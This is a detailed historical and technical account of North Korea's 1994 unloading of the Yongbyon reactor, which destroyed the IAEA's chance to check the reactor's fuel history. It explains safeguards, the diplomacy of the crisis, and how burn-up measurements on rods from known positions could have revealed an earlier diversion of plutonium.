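# North Korea's 1994 reactor fuel discharge and the loss of evidence about the reactor's past

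## The Yongbyon reactor and the question of its first fuel load

In May and June 1994 North Korea removed almost all the fuel from a small nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, had asked to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the reactor and keep them for measurement, but North Korea refused. Those rods could have shown whether the country had secretly removed an earlier load of fuel and extracted plutonium from it, possibly for weapons.

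The reactor started up in 1986, but inspectors first saw it in 1992, so for six years nobody outside the country kept an account of its fuel. North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they must bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force within 18 months. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from Fischer's (1997) history of the agency.

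### The reactor and its fuel

North Korea named the reactor for its electrical output of five megawatts (5 MWe). Plutonium production depends on the reactor's thermal output, which is estimated at 20 to 30 megawatts. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, uses the midpoint of 25 MW, while May, Braun and colleagues (2001), in *Verifying the Agreed Framework*, give a nominal 20 MW.

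The reactor's design goes back to British reactors of the 1950s. Uranium-235 nuclei in the fuel split and release fast neutrons, graphite slows the neutrons so that they can split more nuclei, and carbon dioxide gas removes the heat. Because graphite absorbs very few neutrons, the reactor can run on natural uranium, and its builder does not need an enrichment plant. The British designs were largely unclassified, and Albright thinks North Korea could build such a reactor without much foreign help. Britain had used this type of reactor both to make plutonium for its first warheads and to generate its first nuclear electricity. North Korean officials told the IAEA that theirs was part of an electricity programme.

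The core is a stack of graphite blocks about six metres high and slightly wider than that, with vertical fuel channels running through it. Each channel holds up to ten fuel rods, stacked end to end. A rod is a bar of uranium metal about 50 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick, weighing roughly 6.2 kilograms, inside a thin magnesium-alloy tube.

Sources differ slightly on the counts. Albright and May and colleagues both give 812 channels. Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, lists 812 to 877 channels in all, of which 801 take fuel and 44 take control rods. At ten rods to a channel that makes somewhere between 8,010 and 8,120 places, hence the usual round figure of 8,000 rods and 50 tonnes of uranium. Albright puts the number in the core just before the 1994 unloading at about 7,700, or 48 tonnes, because the operators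 had already taken out damaged rods. (North Korea spoke of only about 100 damaged rods, but these totals are too rough to build anything on the difference.)

The magnesium alloy corrodes when wet, so operators of such reactors normally reprocess the fuel (dissolve it and chemically separate the plutonium) soon after unloading it. A reprocessing plant next to the reactor therefore had a possible civilian explanation. A machine unloads the fuel by lifting the rods through the top of the core. Albright writes that the operators must shut the reactor down first, as the British did at Calder Hall, whose reactors the Yongbyon design resembles. May and colleagues write that the operators could remove some fuel while the reactor ran, but they agree with Albright that a long shutdown would have been the opportunity to replace a large part of the core.

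### Burn-up and plutonium

Plutonium forms in the fuel while the reactor runs. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days, by way of neptunium-239, into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want. Some of the plutonium-239 then absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which spontaneously emits neutrons that can set off a weapon too early. The longer a rod stays in the reactor, the more plutonium it holds and the larger the share of it that is plutonium-240.

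Engineers measure this exposure as burn-up, the heat produced per tonne of fuel, in megawatt-days per tonne. A tonne of fuel that produces one megawatt of heat for 300 days has a burn-up of 300. By Albright's figures, a tonne of this reactor's fuel contains 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium at a burn-up of 300 to 330, and about 2.25 to 2.5 percent of that plutonium is plutonium-240. This share rises to 4.3 percent at a burn-up of 600 and 5.6 percent at 800. Plutonium is weapons-grade if the isotopes 240 and 242 together make up less than six or seven percent of it, so this reactor's plutonium qualified over the whole range of burn-up that Albright considers.

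A laboratory can also work backwards, measuring the share of plutonium-240 in a speck of dust to estimate the burn-up of the fuel it came from, even if the fuel itself is gone. But burn-up varies a great deal within a core. Rods at the centre receive several times the exposure of rods near the edge, so analysts can learn little from a single rod unless they know its position.

For the reactor as a whole, Albright uses a simple formula:

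annual plutonium (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the thermal power in megawatts. C is the capacity factor, the heat the reactor actually produced in a year divided by what it would have produced at full power without a break. Multiplying the two by 365 gives the year's heat in megawatt-days, and each megawatt-day yields about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, a factor that can vary by up to 10 percent with the exact isotopic mix. For 25 MW at a capacity factor of 80 percent:

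25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.0009 ≈ 6.6 kg per year

That is roughly enough for one weapon a year. Albright thinks the reactor could manage about 80 percent at most. At 60 percent, close to the historical average for commercial reactors of this type, the formula gives about 5 kilograms.

The formula's weak point is C, because estimating it requires the reactor's operating history (when it ran, at what power and with which fuel), and North Korea had supplied few records of it. The formula also cannot show how the plutonium was distributed between fuel loads. A reactor that runs for eight years makes the same total whether one load stays in throughout or a second replaces it halfway, but in the second case part of the plutonium has been removed with the first load.

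### What safeguards are for

Safeguards are the measurements, accounts and inspections the IAEA uses to check a country's statements about its nuclear material. Their purpose under Article III of the NPT, quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), is to verify that a state is keeping its promise, "with a view to preventing diversion" of nuclear energy to weapons. Inspectors count and measure material, compare the results with the operator's books, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. May and colleagues describe the standard aim as detecting the diversion of eight kilograms of plutonium within three months.

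All this works well for material that a state has declared. If the list gives 8,000 rods in a pond, an inspector can count them. IAEA staff call this checking the correctness of a declaration. Checking its completeness means finding out whether the state has nuclear material that it left off the list. *Verification of treaty compliance and enhancement of the verification of international treaties* (2019), a briefing from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, distinguishes detecting the diversion of declared material from detecting undeclared material and activities. An inspector looking for omitted material has no listed items to count and has to infer from traces whether it exists.

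In most countries, the IAEA maintains continuity of knowledge through seals, cameras and regular visits. These form an unbroken record of where nuclear material has been, and anything missing shows up as a gap. At the Yongbyon reactor, that record began in 1992. For earlier years, the IAEA had North Korea's own account, whatever foreign intelligence services had seen, and the physical condition of the fuel, the waste and the buildings.

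The agency did not have to prove diversion, however. May and colleagues point out that, under the standard agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors, its governing body of member states, can find against a state merely by concluding that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. A state that blocks inspectors can therefore be found in breach even if what it did remains unknown.

### The 1992 declaration and what contradicted it

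North Korea delivered its initial report, the first full list of its nuclear material, on 4 May 1992. Officials said they had separated under 100 grams of plutonium, all of it from damaged rods, in a single reprocessing campaign in 1990 at a plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors took samples there that summer, and the results did not match this account. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was last purified. Dust from the plant indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium-240 made up about 2.44 percent of the plutonium that North Korea presented but averaged about 2.25 percent in the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. The fuel also seemed to have been irradiated more than the operators claimed. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the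 plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there should be more of both somewhere, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

North Korean officials said that waste from a 1975 experiment with fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the fuel had burned. The mismatch in plutonium-240 is weak evidence on its own, since May and colleagues allow that different batches within one campaign could have produced it. The dating of the dust is stronger evidence. Workers had cleaned the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handled plutonium, with solvents that could in theory have distorted the ratio used for dating, but Albright reports that samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents showed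 the same kind of inconsistency. The case for more than one campaign is therefore good, but there is little basis for any particular quantity of plutonium, which depends on where the extra fuel came from. IAEA inspectors estimated that undeclared fuel from the research reactor could account for a few tens of grams at most, while fuel from the 5 MWe reactor could have yielded several kilograms.

### The refused inspections and the "unique status"

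One way to settle the quantity was to find the rest of the waste. Blix estimated that there were about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram of plutonium, and that much waste is far harder to hide than the plutonium itself. Satellite pictures from member states showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores and had since been disguised, one of them with earth and newly planted trees. North Korea said both sites were military and did not let inspectors take samples. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which would go beyond the places and information ordinarily open to inspectors. The Board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, a step that requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council.

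The withdrawal never took effect in 1993. North Korea suspended it for "as long as it considers necessary" in the DPRK and United States' *Joint Statement* of 11 June, with one day of the notice period left. Its government claimed that this gave it a unique status. The ambassador to the United Nations, Pak (1994), forwarded the foreign ministry's reasoning in *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*. The ministry argued that because the safeguards agreement rested on the treaty, the agreement's legal force was "as good as suspended". Inspectors could service their cameras and seals and confirm that nobody had diverted material since February 1993, but North Korea presented even this as goodwill. The ministry added that the United States and the IAEA had accepted the arrangement in practice by agreeing to limited visits.

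The IAEA disagreed from the start. In a telex of 16 June 1993, summarised in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), Blix replied that the agreement "continues to apply". His legal position looks stronger, because Article 26 kept the agreement in force for as long as North Korea was a party to the treaty, and North Korea had only suspended its withdrawal, not completed it. In practice, though, inspectors could do only what North Korea allowed. It permitted some checks on current activities but ruled out anything that might test its initial report. When the IAEA asked in 1994 to select rods from the core, North Korea classed the request as one of the inspections it had ruled out, according to its own paper in the IAEA's *Communications dated 27 and 28 May 1994 received from the Permanent Mission* (1994).

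### Two accounts of the core

By the spring of 1994, there were two accounts of the reactor's past. North Korea said the reactor still held its first core, loaded in 1986, except for some damaged rods. If so, the reactor's fuel could have yielded only a small amount of separated plutonium, and the extra reprocessing campaigns must have handled either little material or fuel from elsewhere.

The rival account is that the operators used a long shutdown in 1989 to replace much of the first core with fresh fuel, and that the Radiochemical Laboratory then extracted several kilograms of plutonium. They might have replaced anywhere from half the core to nearly all of it. Reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991 fit this account well, but they would also fit three small operations.

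Even the average burn-up of the 1994 fuel might not have shown whether it was the reactor's first core. A first core would have reached a burn-up of 600, the middle of Albright's range for that fuel, if the reactor had run at about 40 percent of capacity since 1986. A second core would have reached it if the reactor had run at about 60 percent since 1989. Neither figure is absurd. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), it was "vital" for the agency to establish whether this was the first core. Because the two suspected waste sites were closed to inspectors, the most direct evidence left was in the individual rods, which were still in their channels in April 1994.

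## How the fuel was removed between April and June 1994

The IAEA had planned to examine the rods the next time North Korea refuelled the reactor. In February 1993 it told North Korea that inspectors would select certain rods as they came out, keep them apart and secure them for later measurement. In May 1993 the IAEA learned that North Korea had postponed the refuelling. Blix described the plan in his September 1994 report to IAEA member states, *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic*.

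North Korea said it had once favoured checking the rods. On 6 June 1994, the head of its atomic energy department sent Blix a telex, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). He wrote that North Korea had told the Board in February 1993 that inspectors could clear up the inconsistencies by verifying the rods during refuelling. According to him, the IAEA had objected and demanded a special inspection of the two suspected waste sites. But the agency was then asking both to verify the rods and to inspect the sites, with good reason, because the rods and the waste were separate evidence about the same plutonium.

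### Notice, refusal and start

In April 1994 North Korea announced that it had shut the reactor down to refuel it. On 19 April it notified the IAEA that it would begin "at an early date", and it planned to start on 4 May. William Perry, the US defence secretary, said publicly that the core contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs, and Albright estimated the amount at 25 kilograms, give or take eight. Governments therefore wanted to make sure that none of the rods went to the reprocessing plant. The IAEA wanted that too, but it also needed the rods as evidence about the reactor's past.

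North Korea was willing to let inspectors check what happened to the rods from then on. Its foreign ministry explained the offer on 3 May in answers to the state news agency, which Pak (1994) passed on to the Security Council in *Letter Dated 5 May 1994 from the Permanent Representative*. Inspectors could watch the unloading, keep all the discharged fuel under seals and cameras, and confirm that nobody diverted any of it. North Korea had already issued visas to five of them. But, citing its unique status, it said it would never allow selective measurement of the rods. If the IAEA persisted, the operators would go ahead with the unloading according to their own plan, with or without inspectors.

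On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA by telex that the operators had "just started" unloading the fuel. That month's messages don't give the exact day, but on 3 May the ministry still described the unloading as a future step, so it began between the planned date of 4 May and 12 May. The ministry was still saying that it had just started two days after the telex, in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 14 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). These statements suggest a start late in that range, but they aren't strong evidence, because North Korea was also arguing that there was still time to select rods and so had an interest in making the start sound recent.

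In the telex of 12 May, North Korea also offered to let inspectors select fuel channels and secure rods, even during the unloading, if the United States held another round of talks that allowed North Korea to give up its unique status as part of a wider settlement. It also wanted the IAEA to show impartiality. The obstacle at that point was therefore political rather than technical. The IAEA had already said that it could not make the scope of its inspections depend on progress in North Korea's talks with another country, and the offer led nowhere.

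### Who was to blame for the missing inspectors

No inspectors were at the reactor when the unloading began, and North Korea blamed the IAEA. In a telex in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 21 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), it complained that the agency had broken a promise to send two inspectors on 26 April to remove the seals and watch the refuelling, with three more to follow. After its notice of 19 April, North Korea had sent four more telexes asking the agency to deal with the seals. When nobody came, the operators removed the seals themselves, for what North Korea called technical and safety reasons.

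According to the same telex, the IAEA had at first refused to attend because North Korea would not let it select and secure rods. This fits the agency's own position that selecting rods was indispensable and had to happen during the unloading. Inspectors who could only watch could not have prevented the loss of evidence.

The complaint is partly fair, since the IAEA had visas for its inspectors and more than two weeks' notice of the planned start, but did not send them. However, arriving earlier would not have let inspectors save the evidence unless North Korea had also allowed them to select rods. It might have warned them how fast the work would go, which turned out to matter a great deal.

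### From the inspectors' arrival to the finding of 2 June

Inspectors left for North Korea on 15 May, according to The Independent's *UN inspectors go to N Korea* (1994). They arrived in Pyongyang on 17 May and were present at the unloading from the next day, by which time some of the rods were already out. The IAEA told North Korea that unloading fuel without the measures it had requested was a serious violation of the safeguards agreement, and Blix wrote to the Security Council on 19 May. He asked North Korea to delay further unloading until the two sides had agreed on arrangements. It declined but agreed to receive IAEA officials for talks. The Independent's *N Korea sets off nuclear alarm* reported that the agency still thought it could carry out meaningful checks on the rods left in the core.

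The two sides met in Pyongyang from 25 to 27 May. The IAEA team again asked to select rods and keep them separate, and North Korea again refused, citing its unique status. They then discussed North Korea's alternative of working out the rods' original positions later from the operators' records and radiation measurements. The IAEA concluded that this would not work, and the talks ended without agreement.

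On 27 May, the last day of the talks and before the team had returned home, Blix wrote to the Security Council that almost half of the fuel was out of the core. The operators had removed it in a pattern that already ruled out some of the measures the agency needed. If they continued at the same rate, the agency would lose its remaining opportunity to select rods "within days", according to the letter as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*. A European diplomat told the newspaper that about five days were left.

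North Korea protested that the team had promised to study the North's method in Vienna, and that Blix had gone to the Council before the team returned. The dates support the complaint about timing. The team left Pyongyang on 28 May, while two inspectors stayed behind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors, Citing Evasion, Leave N. Korea*. But half the fuel had already been removed and the operators were still working, so a study in Vienna would have used up most of the remaining time. North Korea could have removed the time pressure by pausing the work. It said that stopping midway could be dangerous, and its state news agency quoted an analyst who called a suspension "utterly nonsensical".

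The Security Council took up the letter on the evening of 30 May, in a session that lasted five minutes, according to the UN Security Council's *3383rd Meeting* (1994). Its members had agreed on the text of a statement beforehand. In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1994), they "strongly" urged North Korea to unload the reactor only in a way that kept it possible to measure the fuel, as the IAEA required. They also called for immediate consultations and asked Blix to keep inspectors at the reactor. The statement was not binding, and it did not demand a halt to the unloading or mention sanctions.

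The next day the IAEA sent North Korea three options for the rest of the unloading. Blix later reported that any of them would have preserved what was left of the agency's ability to assess the core's history, and the agency had found no technical or safety reason against any of them. This weakens North Korea's safety argument, which in any case was an argument against stopping the unloading, not against setting some rods aside. On 2 June North Korea rejected the options as a repetition of the old demand. The same day, Blix told the Security Council that the opportunity to select rods had gone, six days after his warning and one day later than the diplomat had guessed.

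The operators continued removing fuel and were taking out the last rods on about 8 June (Whitaker 1994, *N Korea offers nuclear inspection too late*). That evening the North Korean foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, visiting Ukraine, said that his country would guarantee the testing, measurement and preservation of its nuclear fuel if talks with the United States resumed. This was close to the offer of 12 May, but almost no fuel was now left in the core to select from. The United States replied that North Korea had "crossed the point of no return".

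### Why the pace surprised everyone

North Korea had told the IAEA that the unloading would take two months, and its ambassador to China gave reporters the same figure in the week the inspectors arrived. Several US and IAEA officials expected it to take considerably longer. The work actually took about a month, four weeks if the operators began just before 12 May or a little over five if they began on 4 May.

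Albright gives two reasons for the speed of the unloading. The operators had a new, faster unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. An IAEA official said it had arrived at the reactor only a few weeks earlier. A second IAEA official said the operators had also started working 24 hours a day.

Unloading the core's roughly 7,700 rods in two months would have required about 130 a day. The operators had almost half of them out by 27 May, so they must have averaged between about 165 a day (if they began on 4 May) and 250 (if they began on 12 May). They removed the other half in about two weeks, at roughly 260 to 325 a day.

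In the IAEA's *Statement Dated 1 June 1994 by a Spokesman for the Foreign Ministry* (1994), North Korea said that fuel removal had gone "at a rather fast pace some time ago" because the operators needed to find out the refuelling machine's maximum efficiency. The spokesman called this normal and saw no reason for anyone to be surprised.

Operators may well want to test a new machine, but the figures do not fit very well with the claim that the fast spell was already over by 1 June. The second half of the core came out at least as quickly, on average, as the first. The operators may have slowed from a peak in late May, but they did not return to anything like the two-month schedule. The need for a test also does not explain why it had to take place while the Security Council was asking for care with the same fuel.

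The speed of the unloading mattered because the IAEA was negotiating on the basis of the announced schedule. If the unloading had taken the announced two months, inspectors would have had another six to eight weeks when they reached the reactor on 18 May. Instead, the agency gave up on selecting rods 15 days later. Blix complained in his letter of 27 May that the rate was not in line with what North Korea had told the agency. A slower unloading would not have given inspectors the right to select rods, but it would have given the Council, the United States and China more time to press North Korea to grant it.

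### How much supervision there was

No inspector was present for the first week or two of the unloading, which people often describe as unsupervised, but IAEA equipment was running throughout. North Korea described this equipment in the paper it gave the IAEA on 27 May. Two cameras in the reactor hall covered the core and the refuelling machine, and two more covered the spent fuel building. A counter with radiation detectors and position sensors registered the rods as they passed through the channel to the storage pond. During an earlier inspection, North Korea had let the agency replace the counter's computers and install a backup power supply for the surveillance equipment.

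This list comes from North Korea, which had strong reason to make it sound complete, but the IAEA's conclusions support its main point. US officials said in May that the inspectors had found the discharged rods in cooling water and saw no sign of diversion. In September Blix reported that inspectors could be "reasonably confident" that nobody had diverted the discharged fuel.

| Measure | In May and June 1994 | What it could show |
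|---|---|---|
| Cameras and rod counter | Running throughout, according to North Korea | Whether rods leaving the core reached the pond |
| Seals | Operators removed some of them to begin unloading | Whether anyone had opened the sealed equipment |
| Inspectors on site | From 18 May | Whether the discharged fuel stayed in the pond |
| Selection and segregation of rods | North Korea refused | Whether the fuel was the first core |

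North Korea accepted supervision only of the fuel's current location. To answer its question about the past, the IAEA needed to know where the rods had been in the core, which inspectors could not establish by counting them on their way to the pond.

Press reports at the time sometimes confused whether North Korea had given notice, admitted inspectors or let them take samples. *North Korea Update*, in *The Christian Science Monitor*, stated in late May that North Korea had not given inspectors access. By then they had been at the reactor for about a week, and the same article mentioned Perry's satisfaction with their reports that nobody was diverting the fuel. In *US prepares for sanctions as N Korea defies the world*, Whitaker (1994) wrote on 2 June that North Korea refused to let inspectors monitor the fuel removal. Six days later he wrote, correctly, that they could watch but not take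 samples. *Row over North Korea refuelling Yongbuyon reactor* (1994), published by the Amsterdam organisation WISE, repeated an allegation that North Korea had not notified the IAEA at all, although the agency itself acknowledged the notice of 19 April.

Inspectors took no samples from the spent fuel rods, although a news agency brief, The Independent's *North Korean reactor inspected* (1994), reported on 25 May that they had. According to the brief, the samples should allow the IAEA to determine whether plutonium could have been diverted, which would have settled much of the dispute. The error probably arose from samples that inspectors took that month at the Radiochemical Laboratory, where they were completing an inspection that North Korea had interrupted in March.

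### What the IAEA said it had lost

Blix wrote in his letter of 2 June that the agency had lost the opportunity to select, segregate and secure rods, and that its ability to find out whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium had been "seriously eroded". He called the situation irreversible.

Nobody could put the rods back in their original channels, but the waste sites were another possible source of evidence about North Korea's plutonium, and the IAEA was still asking for access to them. Together, the refusal of access and the emptied core led Blix to conclude that the agency could not provide assurance that no nuclear material had been diverted.

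The agency was more categorical about the fuel itself. In May it had said that measurements would be "of no value" unless they were made during the unloading. In June, according to a passage that North Korea quoted back to him, Blix reported that any future measurement would have "no practical value". It would have to rely on operators' records that inspectors could not verify, and nobody would be able to reconstruct how the rods had been arranged in the core. North Korea disputed both points. It said that its operators were recording the channel and sequence of every rod and that the inspectors were confirming these records daily.

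Blix repeated the June wording, including "seriously eroded", in his September report. He still described access to additional information and locations as essential to establishing how much plutonium North Korea had produced.

### The June crisis

On 3 June the United States broke off its talks with North Korea and began to seek sanctions in the Security Council. China and Japan opposed them, and within a week US diplomats had fallen back on a plan to introduce sanctions gradually, with no vote expected for several weeks. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, also favoured a gradual approach and wanted an international conference. North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. South Korea called up 6.6 million reservists for its largest civil defence exercise in years, according to *N Korea 'rushing to make bomb'* (Whitaker, 1994).

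The IAEA acted sooner. According to its later account, its Board found on 10 June that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" by preventing the agency from verifying the history of the core. The Board suspended all technical aid except medical assistance. Albright puts the value of the suspended aid at only about $250,000 a year, but North Korea took the suspension as a first round of sanctions. On 13 June it withdrew from the IAEA and announced that inspectors would have nothing further to do in the country.

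North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA did not end its safeguards agreement, which rested on the NPT, and the inspectors stayed. Former US president Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions would make war more likely, travelled to North Korea and met its leader, Kim Il Sung. After the visit, North Korea did not object to inspectors staying at Yongbyon continuously.

On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea had agreed to freeze its nuclear programme. It would not put fresh fuel into the reactor or reprocess the discharged rods while talks with the United States continued, and inspectors could stay to verify this. In return, the United States suspended its drive for sanctions and returned to talks. The freeze addressed the bombs North Korea might make from the about 25 kilograms of plutonium in the discharged rods, but not any plutonium it might already have extracted, because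 North Korea did not agree to let the IAEA investigate past diversion.

Even the freeze was hard to check at first. In July North Korea limited the inspectors to replacing seals and servicing video equipment at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory. They could watch the discharged fuel but not examine the store of fresh fuel, so they could not rule out that operators had taken rods from it to begin reloading the reactor. On 5 September North Korea offered to lift this restriction, citing progress in its talks with the United States. Those talks produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. Under it, North Korea was to keep the freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors in exchange for light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons plutonium.

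## What measurements on rods from known positions could have shown

Measuring the reactor's fuel to test North Korea's account of the reactor was proposed at least as early as January 1993. According to May and colleagues, an IAEA task force that month summarised the inconsistencies in North Korea's initial report and recommended a set of such measurements.

### The sampling plan

A Foreign Office minister told the British Parliament that the selected rods were to stay under seal "pending future analysis" (Hansard, 1994). A short delay would have done no harm. Freshly discharged fuel contains many isotopes that decay within days or weeks, and their radiation masks the signals that inspectors need. After a few months, the longer-lived isotopes are much easier to measure.

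Albright puts the number of rods at "a few hundred", but neither he nor the IAEA, in its September 1994 report to member states, gives an exact figure or a list of positions. One can therefore only infer the logic of the selection from its purpose. With 300 rods, for example, inspectors could have taken one rod from about every third channel, or all ten rods from each of 30 channels.

Inspectors would have needed far fewer than a few hundred rods just to detect a large replacement. If the operators had replaced half the core, ten rods chosen at random would have had a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one replacement. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 95 percent chance even if the operators had replaced only 77 rods, or one percent of the core. But these odds assume that inspectors can recognise a replacement when they measure it, and often they can't from one rod alone.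 The agency probably wanted a few hundred rods so that it could map how exposure varied across the core, from centre to edge, top to bottom and side to side.

### What gamma rays and neutrons show

Inspectors usually measure burn-up using caesium-137. About six in every hundred fissions produce a caesium-137 atom, and the proportion is nearly the same for uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Its half-life is 30 years, so a rod that had been in the reactor since 1986 would still have contained most of its caesium-137 in 1994. Inspectors place the rod behind a slit in a lead shield, with a detector on the other side. The detector sorts gamma rays by energy, which lets inspectors count the 662-kiloelectronvolt rays from caesium-137. The count is proportional to the number of fissions, and therefore to burn-up. Uranium metal absorbs most of these rays within a few millimetres, so the count comes mainly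 from the rod's outer layer. Inspectors correct for this by calculation, or by comparison with rods that a laboratory has dissolved and analysed.

Measuring caesium-137 gives a rod's total burn-up but not its timing. To estimate the timing, inspectors also need a fission product that decays faster, such as cerium-144, which has a half-life of 285 days. In a reactor running steadily, the amount of cerium-144 in a rod levels off after about three years, when it decays as fast as it forms. The amount left at shutdown therefore depends almost entirely on the rod's power over the last two years or so. Dividing the total burn-up (from caesium-137) by the recent yearly burn-up (from cerium-144) gives an apparent irradiation time, the number of years the rod would have needed at its recent power to reach its total burn-up.

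A rod's neutrons come mostly from plutonium-240, which emits about 1,000 a second per gram through spontaneous fission, and from uranium. Albright's figures imply that a rod at a burn-up of 300 contains about 1.7 grams of plutonium, including 0.04 grams of plutonium-240, which would emit roughly 40 neutrons a second. At 600, it contains about 3.2 grams of plutonium, including 0.14 grams of plutonium-240, which would emit roughly 140 neutrons a second. Plutonium-240 emissions more than triple when burn-up doubles because a uranium-238 nucleus has to absorb two neutrons in succession to become plutonium-240. The uranium adds a constant 80 or so neutrons a second, which inspectors subtract.

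Neutrons escape easily from the whole thickness of the rod, so a neutron count is a good check on the gamma count. However, plutonium-240 barely decays on a human timescale, so the neutron count shows only how much exposure a rod has had, not when.

| Isotope | Half-life | What it measures | Left 2 years after discharge | Left after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Total burn-up | 95% | 85% |
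| Caesium-134 | 2.1 years | Exposure, weighted towards the last few years | 51% | 10% |
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | Power in the last two years or so | 17% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,560 years | Total exposure | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The isotopes that are most useful for dating a rod are therefore the ones that disappear first.

### Why position matters

Burn-up varies with height as well as with distance from the centre of the core, because rods at the top and bottom of a channel receive fewer neutrons than those in the middle. A rod's position therefore means both its channel and its height in that channel.

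The following numbers, in megawatt-days per tonne, are invented for illustration. In this example, the centre receives three times the exposure of the edge, and a third of the reactor's output came before a shutdown in 1989.

| Position | Gained 1986–1989 | Gained 1989–1994 | Rod in place since 1986 | Rod loaded in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Midway | 200 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
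| Centre | 300 | 600 | 900 | 600 |

Suppose an inspector measures a rod at 300. It could be an edge rod that has been in the reactor since 1986, a rod from a quarter of the way in, loaded in 1989, or a rod from the very centre, where fuel gains 120 a year, loaded in autumn 1991. All three would give the same caesium-137 count, apart from a small correction for decay, and nearly the same neutron count. If the inspector knows the rod came from the edge, a reading of 300 fits North Korea's account, but a reading of 200 does not.

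The comparison depends on the inspector's estimate of how much irradiation an edge rod should have received, and North Korea's account of the reactor's first years made that harder to determine. An IAEA official told Albright that, according to the North Koreans, the fuel had burned unevenly in that period. They said that an asymmetric pattern of control rods, which absorb neutrons, had reduced the neutron flux on one side of the core, and that chemical impurities in the fuel might have added to the imbalance. Both effects are physically plausible, but North Korea supplied no operating records to support the explanation.

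If control rods had caused a power imbalance in the core, fuel rods on the weaker side would have gained little burn-up before 1989 and would look like later replacements. Inspectors could have tested this explanation if they had known each fuel rod's position. An imbalance should make burn-up change gradually across the core, with low readings on one side, whereas replacement should leave low readings in whichever channels the operators had emptied, with sharp boundaries around them.

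### The pattern each account predicts

If North Korea's account was right, a map of the core would have shown burn-up falling smoothly from the centre to the edge, from 900 to 300 in the example, except where damaged rods had been removed. Those positions should have been empty or held newer fuel, and inspectors could have compared them with North Korea's list of damaged rods.

A partial replacement would have been the easiest to see. Albright notes that operators who unload only part of a core typically take the fuel with the highest burn-up first, because it contains the most plutonium. If they had replaced everything from the centre to the midway point in the example, the readings would fall from 600 at the centre to 400 at the boundary, then jump to 600 just outside it. Neighbouring channels receive nearly the same number of neutrons, so a difference of 200 between them would be hard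 to explain in any other way.

Inspectors could also have used such a map to estimate what was missing. They could have worked out from the old rods outside the boundary how much burn-up the fuel had gained before 1989, then used a calculation of the neutron flux to estimate the burn-up of the removed rods. Albright estimates that if the operators discharged 25 tonnes in 1989, about half the core, the fuel contained about seven kilograms of plutonium. A full core of 50 tonnes would have contained about 14 kilograms.

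Reporting on the talks that failed in May 1994, the Los Angeles Times said the aim was to analyze certain rods to determine their age, and so learn how many had been withdrawn in 1989. That is a fair description of the case in which only some of the rods were withdrawn, although inspectors would have had to infer the age from several measurements.

Full replacement is harder to detect, and knowing the rods' positions would not have been enough, because burn-up in a complete second core would also fall smoothly from centre to edge. In the example, it would fall from 600 to 200 instead of from 900 to 300, but inspectors could have interpreted the lower level only if they knew how much heat the reactor had produced. If the reactor had produced 50% more heat after 1989 than the example assumes, a second core would have reached the same burn-up at every position as a first core with the original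 history.

A very high average burn-up would have favoured North Korea's account. Albright estimates that an average of 800 megawatt-days per tonne would mean the reactor had run at 55 percent of capacity since 1986 if this was the first core, or at 85 percent since 1989 if it was the second. He calls the second case "probably not credible". Mid-range readings would have favoured neither account.

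Inspectors would have needed cerium-144 measurements to separate the two cases in the middle of the range. In the example, a rod in place since 1986 has an apparent irradiation time of 7.5 years wherever it sat in the core, because its total burn-up is always 7.5 times its recent yearly gain. A rod loaded in 1989 has an apparent irradiation time of five years. If the reactor ran at higher average power throughout the later period, a second core's burn-up would be higher, but its apparent irradiation time would still be five years.

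The method still depends somewhat on the reactor's history. If the reactor hardly ran before 1989, a first core would also have an apparent irradiation time close to five years. There is some reason to worry about this, since a US official told Albright that the reactor operated poorly for its first year and a half. But fuel that had hardly been irradiated by 1989 would have contained little plutonium, so a diversion would have mattered least in the most ambiguous cases.

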